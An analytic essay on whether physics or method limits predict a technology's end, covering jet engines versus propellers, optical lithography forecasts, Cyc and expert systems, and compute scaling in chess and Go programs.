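In 1928 Frank Whittle, a cadet at the Royal Air Force college at Cranwell, wrote a thesis on future aircraft design. According to IMechE's *Dawn of the jet age*, he envisaged speeds of more than 500 mph in the stratosphere when RAF fighters reached 150 mph. He reasoned that fast aircraft would have to fly high, where thin air causes less drag. But piston engines and propellers lose efficiency with height, so speed and altitude would both reach a limit without a new kind of engine, as HistoryNet summarises the argument.

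Whittle later thought of using a gas turbine to drive the aircraft with a jet of hot gas, which needs no propeller. Whittle (1945) recalled that his company, Power Jets, ordered an experimental engine in June 1936. A. A. Griffith of the Royal Aircraft Establishment had proposed a gas turbine for aircraft in 1926, according to Feilden's *The contributions of Power Jets Ltd to jet propulsion* (2016). In Germany, Hans von Ohain, working independently of Whittle, developed the engine that powered the first jet flight, by a Heinkel He 178, on 27 August 1939 (*The Converging Paths of Whittle and von Ohain*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2006).

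Piston engines were still improving at the time. In a lecture soon after the war, the engineer R. Banks credited much of their later performance to better fuel and to supercharging, which forces extra air into the cylinders to offset some of the power lost at altitude. Adner and Kapoor (2016), in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, cite the historian Edward Constant, who attributed the progress of piston engines from 1910 to 1945 partly to parts makers such as General Electric and oil companies such as Royal Dutch Shell.

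Constant called the situation a presumptive anomaly. Engineers ordinarily look for a replacement when a machine fails. In a presumptive anomaly, the machine works well and is still improving, but scientific reasoning implies that it will fail under conditions it has not yet met, or that something quite different would do much better. Whittle had identified a limit of the method before progress slowed. A forecaster who studied only the record of aircraft speeds in 1928 would have had no reason to agree with him.

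Propellers stayed efficient at higher speeds than early data implied. In NACA's first high-speed tests, which began in December 1941, propellers with thin blades set at about 60 degrees stayed 85 to 90 per cent efficient at forward speeds up to 500 mph. Sharp losses began at a tip speed of about Mach 0.91. This was 0.05 to 0.10 higher than tests of blade sections had suggested, because air can escape around the end of a real blade. Later propellers, whose blades tapered to a thickness of 2 per cent of their width, were 75 to 80 per cent efficient at an aircraft speed of Mach 0.9, with most of the blade surface moving faster than sound.

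So the propeller alone doesn't explain why Whittle's forecast held. The drag on an aircraft grows roughly with the square of its speed, and the power needed to overcome it with the cube, so flying twice as fast takes about eight times the power. A piston engine produces much the same power whatever the aircraft's speed, and a propeller turns it into thrust:

thrust = propeller efficiency × engine power / aircraft speed

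Even with a perfect propeller, thrust falls as the aircraft speeds up, while drag rises. A jet engine's thrust changes much less with speed. To keep up, a piston aircraft would need an ever heavier engine, and the weight would eventually cancel the benefit of the extra power.

### Speed records since 1939

Piston aircraft have kept racing, so the forecast has had a long test. The speeds before 2017 come from Smithsonian magazine's *World's Fastest Piston-Power Airplane*.

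| Year | Aircraft | Pilot | Speed, mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Fritz Wendel | 469 |
| 1969 | Grumman Bearcat *Conquest 1* | Darryl Greenamyer | 482 |
| 1979 | North American Mustang *Red Baron* | Steve Hinton | 499 |
| 1989 | Grumman Bearcat *Rare Bear* | Lyle Shelton | 528 |
| 2017 | North American Mustang *Voodoo* | Steven Hinton, his son | 532 |

The speed record for piston-engined aircraft rose by about 13 per cent in 78 years. Jets had reached about 670 mph by 1948. Guinness World Records' *Fastest aircraft, piston-engined* still lists *Voodoo*, although Hinton's flight in it did not beat Shelton's speed by the one per cent that the official rules required.

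The record speeds fit the forecast well, but they are weaker evidence that physics caused the slowdown. Nobody broke Wendel's record for thirty years, which *Smithsonian* puts down to the fascination with jets. The later attempts came from enthusiasts with old fighters, and *Voodoo*'s crew worked without pay. A serious programme would surely have gone faster.

How much faster is doubtful. *Voodoo*'s engine produced 3,100 horsepower for the attempt, against 1,425 for a standard Mustang's, but under the cube rule 2.2 times the power gives only about 30 per cent more speed. Engineers at Aviation Partners, which sponsored the attempt, also found strong shock waves on the wing. They reshaped it with 35 carbon-fibre pieces, which they estimated added 28 mph at the same power. By then the air was reaching the speed of sound over the wing as well as the blades, so the propeller's share of the limit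 cannot be determined from the record.

### Technology life cycles

The history of the jet fits a more general theory that management scholars developed in the 1980s. They plotted a technology's performance against the effort spent on it as an S-curve. The curve rises slowly while engineers learn the basics, then quickly, then flattens as the technology nears its limit. Richard Foster argued in a 1986 book that a replacement becomes a threat once its own S-curve begins to climb, and takes over when the two curves cross. He also thought physics could show where the old curve would flatten. For example, the efficiency with which sails turn wind into motion would limit a sailing ship's speed, however much shipwrights refined the design.

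Devendra Sahal suggested a different reason for the flattening. Engineers usually improve an established design by making it bigger, smaller or more complicated, until it becomes too big, small or complicated to work. A forecaster who accepts either account can hope to predict when a technology will reach its limit.

Some cases did not fit the life cycle, though. Iceboxes improved dramatically once they had to compete with electric refrigerators, and gaslight improved enough to nearly bankrupt Edison's young electricity company. Clayton Christensen found that the life cycle gave disk drive manufacturers little guidance, because individual components kept improving long after engineers expected them to stop. He later showed that a new technology can take over while it is still worse on the traditional measure, if customers already have more performance than they need and the new technology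 offers them something else. The old technology then loses its market without having reached a limit.

### Printing circuits with light

Rebecca Henderson's *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (1994) is the most careful test of whether physics can predict the end of a technology. It examines optical lithography, the process that prints circuit patterns on chips.

Chip-makers coat a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, with a light-sensitive chemical called a resist. They then shine light through a mask, which carries the circuit pattern, to project the pattern onto the resist. They strip away the exposed resist and use what remains to guide the next step, such as etching. One chip may need twenty rounds of this. The machine that lines up the mask and projects the image is called an aligner. Its most important measure is the smallest feature it can print, since smaller circuits run faster and cooler.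 In the late 1960s an aligner cost a few thousand dollars and printed features 10 to 15 micrometres wide. By 1994 one cost two or three million dollars and printed features well under a micrometre.

Henderson interviewed more than a hundred people in the industry and collected the costs and revenues of every product development project from 1962 to 1986. When she plotted performance against effort, the result looked like a textbook S-curve, with early gains coming quickly and later ones taking more and more effort. But experts had repeatedly announced since 1977 that the end of optical lithography was near, and it had remained in use past each date they gave.

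The forecasts rested on a standard formula in optics:

resolution = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

Resolution here is the width of the finest detail, so a smaller number is better. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and k1 covers everything else that affects the result, including the resist and how well the chip-maker controls the process. A second formula gives the depth of focus, the distance above and below the wafer's surface within which the image stays sharp:

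depth of focus = k2 × wavelength / (numerical aperture)²

In the late 1970s, experts took k1 to be about 1 and k2 to be 0.5, and believed that the aperture could not usefully exceed 0.167. Aligners then used light with a wavelength of 436 nanometres, or 0.436 micrometres, which gave

1 × 0.436 / 0.167 = 2.6 micrometres

Experts thought it would be hard to use light with a wavelength below about 240 nanometres, and this set the final limit:

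1 × 0.240 / 0.167 = 1.44 micrometres

Henderson calls the 240-nanometre light the "i-line", but that name normally refers to 365-nanometre light, as in Solid State Technology's *Technology interdependence and the evolution of semiconductor lithography*. At that wavelength the limit would have been about 2.2 micrometres.

The aperture of 0.167 came from a rule of thumb. Chip-makers wanted a depth of focus three times the resolution, so that small errors in the wafer's position would not blur the image. Setting one formula equal to three times the other gives

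k2 × wavelength / aperture² = 3 × k1 × wavelength / aperture

The wavelength cancels, leaving

aperture = k2 / (3 × k1) = 0.5 / 3 = 0.167

A larger lens would have printed finer detail than users could keep in focus, because doubling the aperture halves the size of the smallest printable feature but cuts the depth of focus to a quarter. By this reasoning, the only way forward was a shorter wavelength. X-rays and electron beams had much shorter wavelengths, and experts expected one or the other to replace light before the end of the 1980s.

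### How each assumption gave way

The standard aligners of the 1970s projected the image with curved mirrors, whose apertures are very hard to increase beyond 0.167. In 1978 manufacturers introduced steppers, which project through glass lenses and expose a small part of the wafer at a time. Nikon and Canon, Japanese companies with long experience in optics, entered the market in the early 1980s and made lenses that would have seemed impossible five years earlier, and apertures later reached 0.43.

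Such lenses were only useful if chip-makers could work with a much shallower focus. As the old limit approached, they put more effort into controlling focus, and by the early 1990s leading manufacturers needed a depth of focus only about equal to the resolution. Replacing the 3 in the equation with a 1 allows an aperture of 0.5. At 240 nanometres, the depth of focus then falls from 4.3 micrometres to about 0.5, so manufacturers had to hold the wafer in place about nine times more precisely.

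Meanwhile, better resists and tighter production control brought k1 down to about 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories. The table applies these changes to the original 240-nanometre calculation.

| | Numerical aperture | k1 | Smallest feature, micrometres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of the late 1970s | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1.44 |
| Larger lenses | 0.43 | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| Depth of focus equal to resolution | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
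| Better resists and process control | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

The limit fell sixfold even though the wavelength, which the experts had treated as the decisive term, did not change. By 1994 the accepted figure was about 0.2 micrometres. The industry then calculated, again wrongly, that another technology would replace light at the leading edge within three or four years.

### A billion dollars on X-rays

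IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. The first commercial X-ray aligner went on sale in 1978, but X-ray printing never entered mainstream production.

X-ray lithography's wavelength, about a nanometre, was its attraction and also the source of much of the trouble. Powerful X-ray sources were extremely expensive, and the industry put great effort into synchrotrons, the large machines that physicists use to accelerate particles. The masks were a bigger problem. Ordinary mask materials don't stop X-rays, and the new ones that makers had to develop lacked rigidity. Steppers could use masks five times the size of the printed pattern, but an X-ray mask had to be the same size as the pattern, so its details had to be just as small. The required feature size also shrank. Engineers designed the first X-ray aligners to print features of 1 to 1.5 micrometres, but by 1994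 the aligners needed to get close to 0.1 micrometres to be worth buying.

Accounts differ on why X-ray lithography failed. SemiWiki, reporting a conference talk by the lithography veteran William Siegle, mainly blames a false assumption that light would never print below 0.25 micrometres. Adner and Kapoor blame the masks and resists more than the success of optical machines. They studied ten new generations of lithography between 1972 and 2009, and measured the difficulty of each partly by counting trade-journal articles on its mask and resist problems. New machines took over in three years on average when they could use existing masks and resists and the old machines had little room to improve. The average was more than eleven years when the new machines needed new masks and resists and the old ones could still improve a lot.

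On their measure, the mirror-based aligners that X-rays set out to replace were near their limit. X-ray lithography had an opening, but its masks were not ready, and the stepper took the market in about four years. This seems to me the best reading of the dispute, because it explains why X-rays missed even the easy early target. It also explains what the experts of 1977 got right. The mirror-based aligner was close to a method limit, but they mistook this for a limit on printing with light.

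### Immersion and extreme ultraviolet

Chip-makers then moved to shorter wavelengths of light, which the experts had thought difficult, using lasers at 248 and then 193 nanometres. The 248-nanometre machines took about eleven years to dominate the market, largely because existing resists absorbed too little of the new light and chemists had to invent a more sensitive kind.

The next announcement of the end of optical lithography came in the industry's 2001 roadmap. Harry Levinson, who chaired the American lithography group for the roadmap, wrote in *The end of optical on the ITRS lithography roadmap* (2002) that the industry was "clearly approaching the physical limits of optical lithography". He added that without an invention that significantly changed how optical lithography worked, chips at the 45-nanometre generation and beyond would need extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) or electron beams.

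Such an invention, immersion lithography, reached the market in 2005. It fills the gap between the lens and the wafer with water. The numerical aperture cannot exceed 1 in air, but water bends light more strongly, and immersion lenses reached 1.35. Manufacturers also learned to split a dense pattern across several exposures. In the 2016 talk *Forecasting Optical Lithography*, Flagello, a researcher at Nikon, put the features then in mass production at a twentieth of the wavelength, or about 10 nanometres, and wrote, "Nobody predicted this."

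EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Its supporters had expected it to be ready for the 45-nanometre generation, but in 2016 it was still not ready for mass production, and the power of the light source was one of the main problems. Chip-makers began using it in volume in about 2019. The experts of the 1970s were right that light of a much shorter wavelength would take over the finest work, but it did so about thirty years later than they had expected.

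### Why one forecast held and the other failed

The optical formula was as sound as the physics of propellers and still describes the machines that chip-makers use today, but forecasters put the wrong numbers into it.

| Term in the forecast | What set its value | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of sound | Air temperature | Unchanged |
| Blade tips move faster than the aircraft | Geometry | Unchanged |
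| Power needed grows with the cube of speed | Drag | Unchanged, though designers reduced drag |
| Tip speed at which losses begin | Blade shape and thickness | Barely moved, from about Mach 0.9 to 0.91 |
| Numerical aperture, 0.167 | Mirrors and users' focusing rule | Reached 0.5, then 1.35 with water |
| k1, about 1 | Resists and process control | Fell to 0.5 in laboratories, then lower |
| Shortest usable wavelength, 240 nm | Light sources, lenses and resists | Fell to 193 nm, then 13.5 nm |

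In the propeller forecast, engineers could improve some terms, but only slightly. Losses began at a tip speed of about Mach 0.9 in the early tests and about 0.91 with NACA's improved blades. The thinnest blades worked beyond that speed at reduced efficiency, but the cube rule still applied. In the lithography forecast, every important number reflected the equipment or working habits of 1977.

A forecaster could have checked this at the time by replacing each number with its own physical bound. In air the aperture can approach 1. Optics also sets a floor of 0.25 on k1 for closely spaced lines printed in one exposure. At 240 nanometres these give

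0.25 × 0.240 / 1 = 0.06 micrometres

which is 24 times smaller than the supposed limit. No one in 1977 knew how to build such a machine, and its focus would have been extraordinarily shallow. But the distance between 1.44 and 0.06 was a measure of how much the forecast depended on the assumption that lenses, resists and factories would stop improving.

### When belief in a limit makes it come true

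Henderson's other conclusion, which is harder to act on, is that a predicted limit can seem confirmed because people stopped investing in the technology. If X-ray machines had replaced optical ones on schedule, historians could have concluded that optical lithography had run out of short enough wavelengths, as the formula predicted. They would have had no reason to suspect that larger lenses and better resists were possible, because nobody would have paid to develop them. Christensen saw something similar in disk drives. Companies that expected a component to reach its limit moved their money to a competing one, and the original component stopped improving.

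In lithography, the belief in a limit was not self-fulfilling because enough people kept investing in optical methods. Nikon and Canon had lens expertise to exploit, and some chip-makers always preferred improved versions of their existing machines to the cost of changing their production lines.

Propellers had less support. In 1949 an engineer at the propeller maker Hamilton Standard complained that aircraft companies didn't want a high-speed propeller, even a good one. NACA eventually flew a thin supersonic propeller on a modified jet fighter and measured a peak efficiency of 80 per cent at Mach 0.95. By the time engineers had analysed the results in 1957, NACA had disbanded its propeller subcommittee. Interest revived only when the oil crisis of the 1970s made fuel expensive.

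## Expert systems and Cyc: was hand-written knowledge the missing input?

In 1973, AI research also met a predicted limit, this one from mathematics instead of physics. Britain's Science Research Council had asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, to judge the field as an outsider. After two months of reading and talking to researchers, he wrote in the *Lighthill Report* (1973) that most of them were disappointed with the field's first twenty-five years. Enormous sums had been spent on machine translation with very little useful result. Speech recognition worked only with tiny vocabularies, and handwriting recognition appeared "completely out of reach".

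Lighthill blamed one general cause, the combinatorial explosion. As a program gets more items to work with, the number of ways to combine them grows far faster than the number of items.

### Ten choices at every step

If a program searching for a proof can choose among ten possible steps at every point, there are 10^6 (a million) sequences of six steps and 10^12 (a trillion) sequences of twelve. A computer a thousand times faster gets only three steps further in the same time. In theorem proving, Lighthill thought this growth in possible sequences soon cancelled out any gain from faster machines, which is a claim of method limit. In chess, however, faster search kept improving play for decades.

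Now suppose an expert supplies rules of thumb that exclude seven of the ten choices at every step. Only 3^12, or about 530,000, twelve-step sequences remain, fewer than the million for six steps without the rules. The rules speed up the twelve-step search as much as a computer nearly two million times faster would.

Lighthill reported that problem-solving programs worked only when their programmers had built in a great deal of human knowledge about the particular problem. His best example was DENDRAL, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of molecules from mass spectrometer readings. But he counted the need for such knowledge as a setback for AI, since the intelligence came from the people who supplied it.

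Edward Feigenbaum, one of the leaders of the DENDRAL project, drew the opposite lesson from the program. He reasoned that if search failed without knowledge and succeeded with it, knowledge was the scarce input, and people could supply more. He and Lighthill largely agreed about which programs worked, but disagreed about whether a program full of expert knowledge showed that the method had succeeded or failed.

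The AI pioneer John McCarthy pointed out in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and cited no specific papers. Lighthill's report still badly damaged British funders' confidence, and almost a decade passed before the council tried again to start a major programme. As with high-speed propellers, belief in a limit reduced spending on the research that could have tested whether the limit was real.

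### How an expert system reaches a conclusion

Feigenbaum's approach led to expert systems. An expert system has a set of if-then rules, which programmers write down after questioning specialists, and an inference engine, a general program that applies them. Here is a made-up set for checking computer orders:

1. If the order includes a disk drive, it needs a disk controller.
2. If the order needs a disk controller and the main cabinet is full, it needs an extension cabinet.
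3. If the order needs an extension cabinet, it needs a second power supply.

A customer orders a disk drive for a machine whose cabinet is full. The inference engine compares these facts with the rules and finds that only rule 1 applies, so it adds "needs a disk controller" to the facts. Rule 2 now applies, and then rule 3. The engine stops when no rule adds anything new. The program gets from the disk drive to the power supply and can list the steps, although no single rule connects the two. It hardly searches, because the facts determine which rule to use at each step.

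### XCON and the price of changing rules

The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used rules like these on a large scale. Its program XCON, which John McDermott created in 1978 under the name R1, checked orders for VAX computers and worked out which parts they needed. Popular accounts disagree about how much money it saved. A slide presentation, *XCON*, gives nearly $25 million a year with more than 10,000 rules, and a blog post, *The AI That Saved a Company $40 Million a Year*, gives the figure in its title. By either figure XCON was a commercial success, and many other companies began building expert systems.

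The problem was maintenance. Soloway and colleagues (1987) reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change because a new rule can interfere with old ones.

The labour needed for each change to XCON was rising as the program grew, as one would expect if the method itself scaled badly. A forecaster could still have read the situation as an input limit, caused by a shortage of skilled labour. Digital seems to have blamed the method, because it designed a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting XCON in it.

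Getting knowledge from experts into a form that a program could use was slow and costly, a problem that became known as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Expert systems were also brittle, meaning they failed badly on cases their builders had not foreseen. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a paper by Cyc's developers, gives the example of a program for diagnosing skin diseases, whose rules are useless outside that subject and do not prevent it from diagnosing an inanimate object.

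### Cyc's plan to get past the bottleneck

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist who had taught at Stanford, thought both problems arose because expert systems lacked the common sense that any child has, such as the knowledge that nobody can be in two places at once. In 1984, at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, he began Cyc, a project to write that knowledge down by hand.

*CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) explained the idea with a medical rule that if a doctor asks a patient "Do you have x?" and the patient answers yes, then the patient has x. People see at once that the patient might be lying or have misheard. An ordinary expert system contains no knowledge about lying or hearing, so its builders must add each exception by hand after a wrong diagnosis.

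In Cyc, the builders would instead link the doctor's question to more general entries. Asking a question is a kind of communicating, and the entry for communicating requires the listener to understand the message and the speaker to want to convey it. The entry for remembering requires the memory to be accurate. The program applies these three conditions to both the question and the answer, then negates each one to get six ways the rule can fail, including a patient who didn't understand and a patient who didn't want to tell the truth. The builders don't have to write any of the six into the medical rule.

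Lenat and his colleagues expected the same general knowledge to ease the bottleneck. An editor adding an article on britannia metal could copy the entry for pewter and change the differences, so each addition would make the next one easier. They planned to encode about 400 very different encyclopedia articles carefully, then hire up to fifty people to add the remaining articles, roughly 30,000. They estimated that this would take about 150 person-years at one paragraph per person per day.

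Other estimates from the time were higher. According to an article from HSE University, Lenat thought in 1983 that progress towards general AI might take several thousand person-years. The plan therefore included a specific estimate of the work needed for one encyclopedia, but no firm figure for how much knowledge would be enough.

### What the effort bought

Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reported that the team now had a firmer target of a million hand-written assertions and had entered about that many, which took about a hundred person-years. These were meant to act as a critical mass, so that from the mid-1990s the program would gather further knowledge by learning and by reading ordinary language. But Lenat described the learning as still to come, though he had high hopes for the next ten years, and most of the applications he listed were not yet under way.

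The working prototypes were useful. One checked personnel records and could flag an employee whose recorded hire date was earlier than their birth date. Another filled in a table by working out what the user meant by each column and looking up the answers in several databases.

The project continued at a company, Cycorp. *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes the researcher Yuxi Liu, who puts the project's totals at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Liu concludes that the project failed and that the breakthrough Lenat repeatedly predicted never came.

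These totals allow a rough test of whether existing knowledge makes it easier to add more. The first million assertions took about 100 person-years, or 10,000 assertions per person-year. The next 29 million took about 1,900 person-years, or about 15,000 per person-year. Productivity rose only about 50% while the knowledge base grew thirtyfold, far too little to suggest a self-reinforcing process.

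The comparison has weaknesses. Lenat thought the number of assertions was a misleading measure. A single assertion that different professions rarely overlap replaces about a million separate ones, such as "doctors are rarely plumbers", so a well-built knowledge base can be small. Costs also fell sharply after about 2015, but by then Cycorp was concentrating on commercial work, where clients have often already written down their rules.

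More knowledge also brought back Lighthill's combinatorial explosion. A million assertions can form about 500 billion pairs, and 30 million can form about 900 times as many. Lenat's team gave up completeness to keep the program fast, so it could miss conclusions that followed from its assertions. Cycorp's engineers eventually wrote more than a thousand special-purpose inference routines because the general one was too slow. Lighthill had defined the explosion as an obstacle to building a system "on a large knowledge base", so Cyc's supporters had some warning.

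### The case for Cyc and the case against

Cyc's customers are evidence that it was a useful expert system, as XCON was, but neither system shows that a large enough store of common sense starts to grow by itself. The WIRED profile *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016) reported uses of Cyc at Goldman Sachs, the Cleveland Clinic and the US National Security Agency. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described work with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies.

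A better argument for Cyc is the quality of its knowledge. According to a column in Cognitive World, Cyc's 15 million items are worth more than the 70 billion facts behind Google's search bar because they are general. For example, "If you own something, you own all its parts" applies to every house and bicycle. Cyc's conclusions also come with a chain of reasons that a person can check, which matters to a bank or a hospital. But a program can reason reliably and still be extremely expensive to extend, so this defence doesn't answer the question about the bottleneck.

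Defenders can also say that the project was short of money, but Lenat's own account weakens that argument. Cyc's 2,000 person-years fall below his early estimate of several thousand, and its $200 million was about a fifth of what IBM alone spent on X-ray lithography. But in 2016 Lenat spoke of the "doneness" of Cyc, and he told MIT Technology Review that most of what remained to add belonged to particular specialities, such as finance or oncology. If the general knowledge was nearly complete, a shortage of it could no longer explain why the program didn't learn by itself.

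Even Cyc's admirers accepted that logic was not enough. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) called Cyc a "magnificent experiment" that demonstrated the need to go beyond logic, and admitted that he had never managed to use it. The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, credited Lenat as the first to try really hard to make symbolic AI work, but Marcus has long argued for combining symbolic AI with neural networks.

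Lenat was right that a large part of the problem was programs' lack of knowledge. In 1995 he contrasted "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence" with the same sentence ending "because they advocated violence". Working out who "they" are takes knowledge about police and demonstrators, and Lenat thought statistics could not supply it. Language models now handle such sentences routinely, using knowledge they acquired from text without anybody writing rules. The limit in Lenat's method was that his team supplied the knowledge by hand.

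### When a forecaster should have changed their mind

The project's own dates give a way to judge this. Lenat and Guha (1990), in *CYC*, argued that it might conclude within five years. Suppose a forecaster began by thinking an input limit and a method limit equally likely. Suppose also that with an input limit there was a 60 per cent chance that Cyc would be learning largely unaided by the promised date, and with a method limit only 5 per cent. When 1995 passes without it, the probability of an input limit becomes

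(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.30

A second miss in 2005, at the end of Lenat's next ten years, lowers it to about 15 per cent. The starting numbers are invented, but the direction doesn't depend on them. In 1995 the team still had a fair excuse for delay, because it had replaced its original representation language with a more expressive one and was in effect testing a changed method. By 2005 the excuse was much weaker, because the million assertions were ten years old.

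The calculation works only if the theory predicts a date or a size. The 1985 plan partly did. It predicted that the number of new common-sense entries needed for each new article would eventually fall from dozens to about 0.1, after the first few thousand articles. This was a good test because the team could have measured the rate long before Cyc could do anything impressive. But if the rate did not fall, the team planned to build better tools or reorganise the knowledge. And if Cyc failed to improve the programs connected to it, the team allowed that it might not yet have passed the "knee of the curve". With that allowance, the chance of success by any given date might be only 10 per cent even if knowledge was the missing input, and a missed date would lower the forecaster's confidence in the theory only from 50 per cent to 49.

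To settle the matter, a prediction needed to state in advance how large the knowledge base had to be. For example, Lenat could have predicted that adding a new article at a million assertions would take a tenth of the human time it had taken at 100,000, and that an expert system connected to Cyc would beat the same system without it on problems that outsiders had chosen. If both predictions had failed after a tenfold increase in knowledge, "not enough yet" would have been a very poor explanation. The team could have run both tests by 1995.

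## Chess and Go: the same computing power, different results

Since the late 1970s, chess programmers had been running the kind of test that Cyc lacked. They made two copies of a program, gave one more computing power, and counted how many games it won. Go programmers used the same generations of computers and borrowed many of the same ideas, but their programs were still losing to good amateurs years after a machine had beaten the world chess champion.

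The comparison is close but not perfect, because chess attracted more money. IBM built a supercomputer to play chess, whereas *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that individuals, pairs and university groups had written most Go programs. Taiwan's Ing Foundation did offer a prize of more than a million US dollars for a Go program that could beat young trainee professionals on equal terms, according to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*. Nobody had won it when the foundation ended its sponsorship in the early 2000s.

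### Look-ahead and evaluation

A classical game program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, then evaluates the position at the end of each line. In chess, it does this largely by adding up the values of the pieces. It then works backwards from these evaluations, assuming that each player chooses their best move. Programmers call one move by one player a ply.

The usual estimates of the number of moves available at each turn, the branching factor, are about 35 in chess and 250 in Go. Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues (2012), in *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, put them at 37 and 200. Looking six plies ahead in chess means examining 35^6 sequences, which is the combinatorial explosion that worried Lighthill. The extra depth from ten times more computing is

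extra plies = log 10 / log (branching factor)

or 0.65 plies in chess and 0.42 in Go. Programs do better than this by pruning. Once they find a reply that refutes a move, they stop examining other replies to it. At best, pruning reduces the branching factor to its square root, about 6 in chess and 16 in Go. Grace cites an estimate that a chess program needs to be six times faster to search one ply deeper, which agrees.

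| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Branching factor | 35 | 250 |
| Extra plies from 10 times the computing, no pruning | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| Extra plies from 10 times the computing, best pruning | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Extra plies from 1,000 times the computing, best pruning | 3.9 | 2.5 |

A Go program therefore gained about two-thirds as much search depth as a chess program from each new computer. This disadvantage was too small to explain decades of weak play, which was mostly due to problems with evaluating positions.

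### Measuring what depth is worth in chess

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which turn the gap between two players into an expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap / 400))

A player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score 64 per cent, and one rated 200 points above 76 per cent. The curve relating rating difference to expected score has the same shape as the one used in Epoch AI's capability index, and neither scale has a maximum.

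Ken Thompson of Bell Labs, whose machine Belle was then the computer world champion, had Belle play against versions of itself that differed only in how far they looked ahead. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) tabulates the results. Between depths of three and eight plies, each extra ply added an average of 246 rating points. A second experiment, covering four to nine plies, gave an average of 217. Since ten times more computing lets a program search about 1.3 plies deeper, it should have added roughly 280 to 320 points.

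Heinz objected that matches of 20 games are far too short. If one version scores 75 per cent over 20 games, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 56 to 94 per cent, or a rating gap of 40 to 480 points. Heinz wanted at least a thousand games per match, and played 14,650 between versions of the commercial program Fritz 6. Searching seven plies instead of six added 169 points, while searching twelve instead of eleven added only 84, so the returns were diminishing but still far from zero.

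Some of the decline may come from chess itself. The deeper version lost about 11 per cent of its games at every depth, but the share of draws rose from 31 to 52 per cent. If good play by both sides tends to end in a draw, the rating gap will shrink even as the moves keep improving.

These measurements were good enough to forecast with. Ken Thompson later recalled estimating in the early 1980s that a program searching 12 or 13 plies could compete for the world title. Belle searched about eight. Searching four or five plies deeper, at a factor of six per ply, would require a machine 1,300 to 7,800 times as fast. According to Coding Horror's *Chess*, the line of machines that led to IBM's Deep Blue went from 50,000 positions a second in 1985 to 200 million in 1997, a 4,000-fold increase. In 1997 Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov under standard tournament time limits, according to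 AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*.

The estimate of the speed needed was about right, but it did not give a date. If computers had doubled in speed every two years, a gain of that size would have taken 21 to 26 years. IBM did it in 12 by paying for hundreds of special chess chips.

### How much came from software

Grace found that chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades and that hardware was responsible for roughly half of this, though she called the estimates very noisy. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) seems to contradict her. Among chess programs from 1957 to 2019, it found that ten times more computing was associated with 242 more Elo points, and that differences in computing accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in strength.

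The 88 per cent figure overstates the role of hardware. Newer programs had better software as well as faster machines, so a line drawn through their results includes the gains from both. Separating their effects requires holding either the hardware or the software fixed.

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke ran a modern chess engine, Stockfish 8, with its search cut back to what older computers could have managed. The engine matched Kasparov's rating of about 2850 at the speed of a 486 desktop computer from 1994. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke estimated the engine's rating at about 3000 on an ordinary 1997 computer. With better software, beating Kasparov in 1997 would not have required a supercomputer.

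Hippke estimated that software had made chess programs 100 to 1,000 times more efficient. Desktop computers became about 1,400 times faster between the 486 and 2020, so hardware and software contributed similar amounts, with hardware somewhat ahead. This is close to Grace's estimate of half. The test slightly overstates what the old machines could do, because Hippke gave the engine more memory than they would have had. Modern software also had a smaller advantage on the slowest computers, which suggests that some of the software gains depended on faster hardware.

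The result of the opposite experiment is harder to interpret. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* describes a match in which Stockfish beat Rebel 6 in all 1,000 games. Because Rebel 6 scored zero, the match shows that it is much weaker than Stockfish but not how much weaker.

### Why faster computers did so little for Go

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory. Stones don't differ in value as chess pieces do, and a player with less territory may have the better position. A stone can decide a fight hundreds of moves later. Gelly and colleagues report that the best hand-written evaluation functions judged positions at beginner level. Searching one move deeper with such a function yields a poor judgement of a slightly later position.

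In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted this difficulty, calling the principles of Go "more qualitative and mysterious than in chess". Bouzy and Helmstetter (2004) considered searching the whole board impossible and programs built on hand-written knowledge very difficult to improve. Go programmers had run into the same bottleneck as the builders of expert systems.

In Go, the weaker player can place extra stones at the start to even out the game, and the size of this handicap can be used to measure programs' progress. In 1998 very strong players could still beat programs after giving them 25 to 30 stones. The trainees in the Ing contests never lost to a program when giving it fewer than 11 stones. Grace estimates that Go programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades. But the British Go Association says that faster processors did not help, because the best programs scaled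 badly with computing power, if at all.

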